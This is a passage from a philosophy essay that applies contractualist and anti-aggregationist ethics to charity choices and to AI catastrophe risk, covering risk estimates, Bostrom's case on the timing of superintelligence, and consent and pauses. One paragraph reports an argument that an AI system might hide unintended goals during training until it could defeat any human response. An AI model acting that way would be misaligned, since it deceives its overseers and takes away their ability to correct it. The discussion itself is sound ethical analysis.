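If claims against death are relevant however small the probability, the nets take priority over Mary. But the 200 people then also take priority over Amy, because their claims add up to two expected deaths and hers to half of one. The reply therefore contradicts the judgment that Fischer and his collaborator used to move from certain harms to risky ones. It also means that reducing the man-made risk could again be a better use of money than nets. Eight billion claims of one in 300,000 add up to about 26,700 expected lives, which would cost $110 million to save with nets, so a project that achieved this reduction for less would be better. If merely possible people also have claims, as Fischer and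 his collaborator grant for the sake of argument, we could add those too, which would restore most of the longtermist's original total.

A more cautious version of the reply would weight claims by probability before judging whether they are relevant. For nets to compete with helping Mary, this version must count claims 690 times weaker than hers. It must then also count the claims of the 200, which are only fifty times weaker than Amy's. Protection from the man-made risk must likewise compete with nets, because the claims to it are only 440 times weaker than a net recipient's. This version would still exclude asteroid projects and people in the far future, since their claims are at least millions of times weaker. It also leads to a cycle in which we might have to choose nets over Mary, a cheap project against the man-made risk over nets, and Mary over that project.

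The appeal to relevance therefore readmits some projects that longtermists favour, but the cautious version does so only for the sake of people alive today. Fischer can use the appeal to defend nets against Mary's claim, but not while also holding that Amy's claim defeats the claims of the 200.

He has two other replies. One is to compare only the options that a philanthropist already takes seriously, which usually don't include Mary. This helps someone choose between AMF and an extinction project, but it doesn't explain why she should ignore a patient she could save for a million dollars, when the same money spent on nets would save more than 200 people.

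The other is that people have weaker claims to large amounts of our resources than to small amounts. If we divide each claim by its cost, the net recipient's claim is about 240,000 times as strong as Mary's. But that is also the number of people we could save with nets for the price of curing her. If we always divide by the cost per person helped, we rank charities by expected lives saved per dollar, as people who add up claims already do.

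### Neighbours, research and large budgets

Even among people alive today, the ex ante view may not favour the people GiveWell would help. A one-in-690 chance of another fifty years is worth about 27 days of good life. A critic of Rethink Priorities suggests that we might have to help needy people we know instead, even if they benefit a hundred times less than the global poor could, because we can be much surer of helping them. Any certain benefit worth more than a month of good life would be enough to give them priority.

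The only grounds Fischer and his collaborator consider for giving priority to people close to us are special ties and past injustice. If Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window, and can either repair it or save a stranger from an agonising death, he should save the stranger. They also doubt that homeless people in a rich country have stronger claims than much worse-off people abroad just because they are our fellow citizens. The critic's argument doesn't depend on such ties, because it would apply equally to a stranger we could help with certainty.

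The ex ante view also has an odd implication for the research that donors rely on. Whether we may investigate helping other people can depend on whether we consider them together or one after the other. Suppose we are about to help A, and could investigate whether to help B or C instead, after which we would be equally likely to help any of the three. A's chance of being helped would fall by 67 percentage points, while B's and C's would rise by only 33 each, so A has the strongest claim and we shouldn't investigate. But if we consider B first, A loses 50 points and B gains 50, so their claims tie. If we then consider C, A and B lose 17 points each and C gains 33, so we should go ahead.

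The size of the budget also matters. Each additional net protects a different person, so a larger budget for nets doesn't strengthen any recipient's claim. But each additional dollar that reduces a shared risk strengthens everyone's claim. A programme that removed a twentieth of a one-in-30 risk would reduce each living person's risk by one in 600, slightly more than a net does. Non-aggregationists could therefore prefer nets to a small project to reduce extinction risk, but prefer a large one to nets, without adding any claims together.

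This comparison uses the average effect of a net, but some identifiable people gain far more. One reader calculated that if someone with a weak immune system has a 30% chance of catching malaria in a year, and a 50% chance of dying if she catches it, a net might reduce her risk of death by as much as 15 percentage points. Few programmes could reduce the risk of extinction by that much, so a strict non-aggregationist who could find such people would usually give them nets.

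### Which contractualism?

Another reader objected that "contractualism" names a broad family of theories, some of which are equivalent to classical utilitarianism. Even Scanlon's central thesis, that an act is wrong because we can't justify it to others, doesn't imply that we must compare claims one pair at a time. Fischer agreed that the family is broad and said the summary at the start of the report was a simplification.

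Under one of these views, we should follow the principle that someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being any of the people affected. If the choice is between helping Mary and providing 167 million additional nets, she would almost certainly be one of the people who would receive a net, so choosing the nets would improve her chance of survival most. She considers only her own prospects but reaches the same answer as someone who adds up lives.

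In reply to a different complaint about the title, Fischer suggested a longer one, claiming that if Scanlonian contractualism is true, Curran's work on ex post claims and Fischer's on ex ante claims together make it likely that we should fulfil our duties to distant strangers through "high impact, high confidence interventions like AMF". This claim is easier to defend than the original title, but it depends on Curran's argument about shared risks, and the volcano case counts against that argument.

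### Sure things

Curran suggests that contractualists who measure claims ex ante, but still want to help people in the far future, should look for "sure thing" projects, which we can be fairly confident will benefit someone. Her examples are leaving money in trust and speeding up progress, perhaps by funding research, public health and literacy. If living conditions will keep improving anyway, bringing those improvements forward by five years would make people at any given date better off than they would otherwise have been.

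She doubts that even these projects would compete well with helping people now, because each person may gain very little. If each year of progress makes a life 0.2% better, someone who lives for eighty years would gain the equivalent of about ten months of good life from progress coming five years sooner. That person's claim is only about a sixtieth as strong as that of a patient who would otherwise lose fifty years, but much stronger than that of someone who needs a net, which is worth only 27 days.

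But no ordinary donor could bring all human progress forward by five years. On the same assumptions, a project would have to bring it forward by about five and a half months to match what one net does for one person. If living conditions eventually stop improving, bringing progress forward will not benefit anyone born after that.

A trust fund doesn't have this problem, because it could pay for treatments that save people's lives. But the case for it depends on Curran's assumption that future people have complaints like ours. If we instead follow Fischer and his collaborator and ask how likely each possible person is to exist, nobody has more than a minute claim, even if the fund is certain to save a thousand people. So a contractualist can't accept both Curran's advice about trust funds and Fischer and his collaborator's argument for ignoring future people.

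Contractualists who measure claims ex post have more options, since they need only be confident that a project will help someone. But Curran points out that the project must still make a large difference to the probability of a benefit or harm. They therefore can't justify eliminating a risk that is already tiny, though this at least lets them ignore Pascal's mugger.

### Dividing a donation between theories

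Fischer claims that if we have any credence in views of this kind, we probably shouldn't give everything to work on existential risk. He isn't trying to show that donors should give all their money to AMF. He admits that the ex ante view treats unidentified people badly, but he thinks every moral theory has terrible implications in some cases, so he prefers to look for choices that several theories support. One critic replied that the view is so clearly wrong about unidentified people that it deserves negligible weight at most.

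Even if we give anti-aggregationism some weight, Fischer's claim depends on how we combine theories. Suppose a donor with $1 million has 80% credence in an aggregative theory and 20% in an anti-aggregative one. Every $4,000 would save one life if spent on bed nets, or 4,000 expected lives if spent on AI safety, using Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population estimate. The aggregative theory favours funding AI safety, and the anti-aggregative theory favours funding nets.

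She could divide her money in proportion to her credences and spend $200,000 on nets. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, considers a similar choice, in which a banker has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health. If the donor divides her money this way, Fischer's claim holds, because nets receive something however small her credence in the anti-aggregative theory is. But the division ignores how much is at stake according to each theory. Spending $200,000 on nets saves fifty people from malaria but, according to the aggregative theory, forgoes 200,000 expected lives.

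Alternatively, she could maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, an approach that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). She scores each option according to each theory, multiplies the score by her credence in the theory, and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose that the aggregative theory gives nets a score of 1 and AI safety a score of 4,000 for each $4,000, while the anti-aggregative theory gives nets 1 and AI safety 0. The totals are

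- nets: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1
- AI safety: 0.8 × 4,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 3,200

The totals are the same for every $4,000, so unless additional money becomes less effective, she should spend the whole million on AI safety. She should buy nets instead only if she is more than 99.975% confident in the anti-aggregative theory, so Fischer's claim fails.

An anti-aggregationist could object that these scores underestimate how wrong it is to abandon someone with a strong claim. But at 20% credence, the result would change only if the anti-aggregative theory gave AI safety a score of about −16,000 for each $4,000, or about −160 trillion if there will be 10²⁴ future people. The vast number of future people therefore still determines what the anti-aggregationist ought to do, even though she rejects deciding this way, because one of the theories she is unsure about is aggregative.

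We could prevent this by giving both theories equal stakes, so that each gives a score of 1 to the option it favours and 0 to the other. The table shows how much of the donation would go to nets.

| Credence in the anti-aggregative theory | Proportional division | Expected choiceworthiness, original scores | Expected choiceworthiness, equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Nothing | Nothing |
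| 20% | 20% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 60% | 60% | Nothing | Everything |
| 99% | 99% | Nothing | Everything |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | Everything | Everything |

Bed nets are much more competitive if the two theories are given equal stakes, but they still receive nothing unless the donor thinks the anti-aggregative theory is more likely true than false.

An anti-aggregationist might refuse to assign scores. If she ought to choose nets over Mary, the man-made risk over nets, and Mary over the man-made risk, no set of scores can fit all three judgments. To divide her money proportionally, she only needs to know which option each theory recommends. But if all three options are available, a theory with such a cycle may not recommend any of them.

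## How AI catastrophe risk looks from the position of each person alive today

A donor who thinks future people have no claims on her still has to consider the about eight billion living people an AI catastrophe might kill. These people can ask her, or their governments, to make the catastrophe less likely. They can also ask AI developers what right they have to create the risk.

### Two seconds or six months

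The first request depends heavily on how much we can reduce the risk, as two invented cases show. In one, a donation cuts the risk that AI kills everyone by one in a billion, which would cost $100,000 on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures. In the other, a policy cuts the risk by one percentage point, which raises the chance of survival for each of the eight billion people alive today by the same amount. The table adds two intermediate cuts. Its figures are based on the assumptions that each person would live another fifty years without a catastrophe and that one car trip in ten million ends in a fatal injury.

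| Cut in the risk | Expected lives saved | Gain for each person | Car trips with the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion (the donation) | 8 | 1.6 seconds | A hundredth of a trip |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 4.4 hours | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 18 days | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 (the policy) | 80 million | 6 months | 100,000 |

Nobody has more than a minute claim to the donation. But even someone who adds up claims without limit should reject the donation if she counts only living people, because spending $100,000 on bed nets instead would save about 24 of them.

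The policy is different. Someone who makes two car trips a day would take 137 years to accumulate a 1% risk of death. Many people run a fair part of that risk over a lifetime for their own convenience, but it seems plausible that we are permitted to refuse to run all of it at once for a stranger. If so, the claims to the policy pass the Sacrifice Test. That alone doesn't make them relevant, but if they are relevant, together they weigh as much as 80 million claims against certain death.

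Pairwise comparison still favors saving a single dying patient over adopting the policy, because the patient's claim is a hundred times as strong as anyone else's. Assessing the claims ex post doesn't help, because the catastrophe would kill everyone or no one. I find this verdict harder to accept here than in the case of Arthur's donation, because we can no longer say that each person who loses out loses almost nothing.

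So for limited aggregationists, the answer changes somewhere between the first row and the last. Curran is right that the size of the reduction is what matters, but a policy can't remove more risk than exists. Someone who thinks the total risk is one in 1,000 will therefore think that no policy could achieve the reduction in the last row.

### How large the risk might be

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley collect several estimates of existential risk from AI. In 2020 Toby Ord put it at 10% over the next century, combining a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance that it leads to catastrophe. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith put it at more than 10% by 2070. The median machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. Shulman and Thornley's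 own estimate is closer to Ord's. They warn that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

These figures are several years old, and AI has advanced so quickly since then that we shouldn't treat them as current forecasts. They also don't measure anyone's risk of death, because a takeover that left people alive but powerless would count as an existential catastrophe, and so would a disaster in 2115, when nearly everyone alive today will be dead. If we spread Ord's 10% evenly over the century and assume the catastrophe kills everyone, a person with fifty years to live faces a risk of about 5%.

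Other people think the danger is much smaller. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the common argument that AI systems with many different goals will seek power because it helps them achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that money would help him achieve many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument shows that AI will disempower humanity only if AI systems care so little about anything else that they would do this to gain power. He thinks the leading arguments don't establish that we will build such systems.

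Thorstad accepts that training can give systems goals we didn't intend. One agent was meant to use keys to open chests, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He points out, though, that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that language models understand moral instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every human being tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

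This is weak evidence about how a far more capable system would behave. Shulman and Thornley argue that a system with other goals would have reason to perform well in training and hide those goals until it could defeat any human response. Thorstad grants that such goals might be hard to detect. His objections weaken the argument for catastrophe, but they don't show that the risk is negligible.

Doubts about the risk can change an anti-aggregationist's view more abruptly than an aggregationist's. Suppose someone lowers her estimate of the risk from 10% to 0.01%. If she adds up claims, eliminating the risk is now worth 800,000 expected lives instead of 800 million, which is still a lot. If she is a limited aggregationist, she may stop counting any of the eight billion claims she counted before.

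### What people would pay for their own safety

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They combine Ord's estimate for AI with his estimates of 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. This gives at least a 17% chance over the next century of a catastrophe that kills five billion people or more, or about 1.85% over the next decade. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, ten times her risk of dying in a car accident.

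They propose a set of precautions that includes monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, tightening laboratory security, reviving arms control and funding AI safety research. They expect a decade of this to cost the US government less than $400 billion, with up to $10 billion going to AI, and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points, because the catastrophe might spare four people in nine. The benefit to Americans is

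- 330 million × 0.055% = 181,500 expected lives
- 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The $7 million is the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a statistical life, which it bases on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The last line applies the government's highest discount rate, 7% a year, for ten years. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, and that share alone is worth more than the precautions cost. On Shulman and Thornley's less cautious assumptions, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

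Anti-aggregationists might be able to accept this calculation's conclusion without adding anything up. The calculation itself looks like the kind of argument they reject, because it adds up small benefits to hundreds of millions of people. But if we divide the figures by 330 million, each American pays about $1,200 for a reduction in risk worth about $1,960 to her, or about $1,570 if we count only people alive today. The strongest objection to the programme then comes from someone who pays $1,200 and gets less than that in return, perhaps because she is very old. A contractualist can compare her claim with that of a young person whose risk of death falls by one in 1,800, and hers isn't obviously stronger.

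This works only if the programme replaces ordinary private spending. If the $400 billion comes out of hospital budgets, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived, and each of them has a claim about 1,800 times as strong as a taxpayer's.

The programme is also a more expensive way to save lives than bed nets. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill five billion people saves five million expected lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. On Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate, a cut of 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000 each. Both figures are far below what Americans will pay to protect themselves, but the first is about twenty times the cost of saving a life with nets, and the second about four times. Even on an aggregative view, then, these figures justify the programme as a way for Americans to protect themselves, but not as the best way to help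 living people in general.

Shulman and Thornley's case is modest compared with some economic models. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2025 estimate by the economist Charles Jones that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a benevolent social planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even on the AI researcher Yann LeCun's risk estimates, which are among the lowest of any expert. But such a planner maximises total welfare, so it doesn't have to justify the spending to a patient who dies because of it.

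Shulman and Thornley also recommend their approach to longtermists, because a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and would lose their support.

### Surgery on eight billion patients

So far we have asked only who should reduce the risk. But AI developers create it, so a person they kill can complain of being harmed as well as of not being helped.

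*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) defends taking the risk of building superintelligence by appealing only to the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom thinks building it is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of her disease than like playing Russian roulette with humanity, as critics often describe it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including old age.

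In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, everyone will have the annual mortality of a healthy 20-year-old, and can expect to live another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of disaster, launching it now rather than never increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. This depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

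Bostrom doesn't conclude that we should launch as soon as possible. In his other models, we can wait while research makes AI safer, and the best delay depends on how quickly the risk falls. A short wait is enough if the risk falls very fast, and waiting achieves little if it hardly falls. He finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. He suggests that we might move quickly until we have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers will learn most about its safety once they can study the system itself.

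Jones's 2024 model is less favourable to growth alone. As *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* summarises it, explosive growth is worth the existential risk only if extra wealth stays unusually valuable as people get richer, or if AI also greatly extends life. An anti-aggregationist would agree, but for a different reason. However many people would get richer, each has only a weak claim compared with someone who might be killed, while a person with a fatal disease has a strong claim.

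### Young and old

If launching superintelligence improves everyone's prospects, nobody has an ex ante complaint against it. But Bostrom acknowledges that people differ in what they stand to gain. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch.

To see how their claims might conflict, imagine a girl with 70 years left to live and an old man with five. If superintelligence goes well, each gets another 20 years. If it goes badly, both die immediately. The table compares launching it now with never launching it.

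| Risk of disaster | Girl's expected change | Old man's expected change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gains 11 years | Gains 17.5 years |
| 30% | Loses 7 years | Gains 12.5 years |
| 50% | Loses 25 years | Gains 7.5 years |

At a 10% risk of catastrophe, launching is better for both of them. At 30%, their interests conflict, and pairwise comparison favours the old man because he has more to gain than the girl has to lose. Limited aggregation favours the side with the greater total, so two children would outweigh him. At 50%, the girl has the stronger claim.

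These comparisons measure claims in years of life, which gives a strange result on Bostrom's figures. A person killed by superintelligence loses 40 years on average, compared with a world that never builds it. A person who dies of cancer because nobody built superintelligence may lose 1,400 years. If only years matter, the cancer patient's complaint is up to 35 times as strong, although both people die early.

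One response is that nobody has much of a claim to live longer than any human being ever has. Bostrom considers a similar view, that a life is like a cup that is more or less full after about seventy years. He thinks this seems plausible mostly because old people now tend to be ill, lonely or in pain. Even so, in one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds were willing to give up no more than a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that a healthy year may be very valuable at 90, but it is much weaker evidence that one would be at 900.

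The two complaints also differ in kind, because the developers would kill one person but fail to save the other. Most of us think killing is harder to justify than failing to save, so even if both people had the same amount to lose, we shouldn't treat their complaints as equally strong.

### Scattered deaths and shared ones

Ex ante and ex post views can disagree about whether developers may impose a risk at all. Richard Endörfer illustrates this in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, 2025) with people who live under flight paths but never fly. Each of ten million people has a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling debris. Ex ante, nobody has more than a trivial complaint about air travel. But someone will almost certainly be injured, and ex post her complaint is much stronger than any passenger's.

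Critics say the ex post view would therefore forbid nearly everything. Endörfer, who defends it, replies that people have such a veto only if someone is almost certain to suffer the harm. Even then, a practice can be acceptable if it prevents more harms of the same kind than it causes. Ambulances may drive through red lights, even though this will occasionally kill someone, because more people would die if they waited.

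AI might kill people through scattered accidents or in a single catastrophe. Suppose 5,000 people have a disease that will soon kill them, and either of two AI systems would find a cure in time. The first would also cause accidents that give each living person an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, so about 8,000 people would die. The second would have a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and would otherwise harm nobody.

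| View | Scattered accidents | One-in-ten risk to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, pairwise comparison | Permitted | Permitted |
| Ex ante, limited aggregation | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Ex post, pairwise comparison with tie-breaking | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Ex post, limited aggregation | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A one-in-a-million risk of death is trivial compared with certain death, so both ex ante views permit the first system. Ex post, about 8,000 people will almost certainly die if we use it and 5,000 if we don't. Their claims are equally strong, so on the ex post view we should save the larger group.

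Each healthy person's claim against the second system is a tenth as strong as a claim against certain death, both ex ante and ex post. Pairwise comparison favours the patients. But under limited aggregation, claims of this strength are surely relevant, and eight billion of them easily outweigh those of 5,000 patients.

The view in the third row is the most troubling because it forbids a system that will kill about 8,000 people but permits one that will kill 800 million in expectation. Of the four views, only limited aggregation with ex post claims rules out both systems. This may be a reason to prefer it, although it has trouble with smaller shared risks, such as the one in Arthur's case.

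The table also treats exposing people to danger as no worse than failing to protect them. If developers need a stronger justification for exposing people to danger, some of the permissions might not hold.

### Compensation and consent

We often permit risky activities on condition that those responsible pay for the harm they cause. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can't explain why they should pay the people who are actually injured. Suppose that Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses an arm to debris falling from a plane, and that $500,000 would compensate him. Before the accident, his one-in-a-million chance of receiving that sum was worth 50 cents. So on the ex ante view, the airlines might as well have given everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and Jeb nothing afterwards, which Endörfer calls callous.

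AI developers could compensate people for financial losses or minor injuries, but not for their own deaths. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. No company could afford to compensate everyone in advance for a one-percentage-point risk of death. At $7 million per statistical life, the payments would be $70,000 per American, or about $23 trillion for the United States alone.

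Bostrom's argument resembles an offer to compensate people in advance, because each of us gets a chance of a very long life in return for a risk of early death. Endörfer's objection might apply here too. If superintelligence started killing people, they would take little comfort in knowing that the gamble had been a good one. But the same is true of a patient who dies in an operation that gave her the best chance of survival, and we don't usually think her surgeon was callous for operating.

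But the surgeon had her permission. A hospital may not operate on someone against her will, even if it expects the operation to extend her life, let alone on her whole town because most of the residents have heart disease. Contractualists don't require actual consent for every risk, since that would rule out driving. But according to Endörfer, people can also object to being treated unfairly or having their autonomy threatened, whatever the consequences for their well-being. We may not fire a gun at a stranger's legs, even if we will compensate him fully for any injury. A company that risks everyone's lives without asking them may be doing something similar, even if it expects most of them to benefit.

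Some of the supposed beneficiaries object. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, including Bostrom's. Bostrom could reply that people can be wrong about what is in their interest. But people can also reasonably disagree with him about how likely a disaster is, or how much they would value a life of 1,400 years. Bostrom himself notes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die at once.

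A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* worries that people will quote the paper as a general argument for speed. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replies that he would not endorse the paper's perspective all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view.

### Waiting a year

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. Häggström had earlier criticised Amodei, too, for advocating acceleration.

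Endörfer discusses a principle that people can reasonably reject a risky practice if a safer version would bring similar benefits. If waiting a year would bring the same medical advances with less danger, this principle gives some support to a healthy 30-year-old who objects to going ahead now. But someone who will die during that year would not get similar benefits from waiting.

Suppose that superintelligence is ready today with a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that a one-year pause would reduce the risk to 9%. The policy at the start of this section achieved the same one-point cut, but here we know who would be harmed by it. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people will die during the pause. If a successful launch would have saved all of them, the pause loses 56 million expected lives, because there was a 90% chance of success. It saves about 80 million, so someone who adds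 up lives will favour the pause, though not by a wide margin.

Under pairwise comparison, we should launch today. A patient who will die this month loses a 90% chance of rescue if we wait, while nobody else gains more than one percentage point. The same reasoning counts against waiting whenever superintelligence would save someone who is about to die, unless waiting would reduce everyone else's risk by nearly as much as it lowers that person's chance of rescue. A view that implies we should ignore small reductions in AI risk when we give to charity can therefore also imply that we should accept a large AI risk for the sake of the sickest person alive.

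A limited aggregationist can favour the pause if one-point claims are relevant to the patient's. She can also point out that the disease kills the patient, whereas the developers would be responsible for a catastrophe. A government that enforces a pause not only fails to help the patient but stops someone else from helping. But we may stop a rescuer from driving through a crowd to reach one person.

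All of this assumes that the pause works, and Bostrom lists many ways it might not. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might improve during the pause and make progress more sudden when it ends. A pause that comes too early might make people unwilling to accept another one when it would help more. If a pause would reduce the risk by only one in 100,000, each healthy person's claim to it is about as strong as a claim to be spared the risk of 100 car trips, and a limited aggregationist would probably have to side with the patient.

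Even a pause that lowers the risk can be hard to justify one day at a time. If the risk falls steadily by one percentage point over the year, each day of waiting reduces it by about one in 36,500, which is roughly the risk of 270 car trips. That reduction may well be too small to count against a dying patient's claim. A limited aggregationist who decides every morning whether to wait until tomorrow may therefore launch on the first day, although she would have approved a year-long pause.
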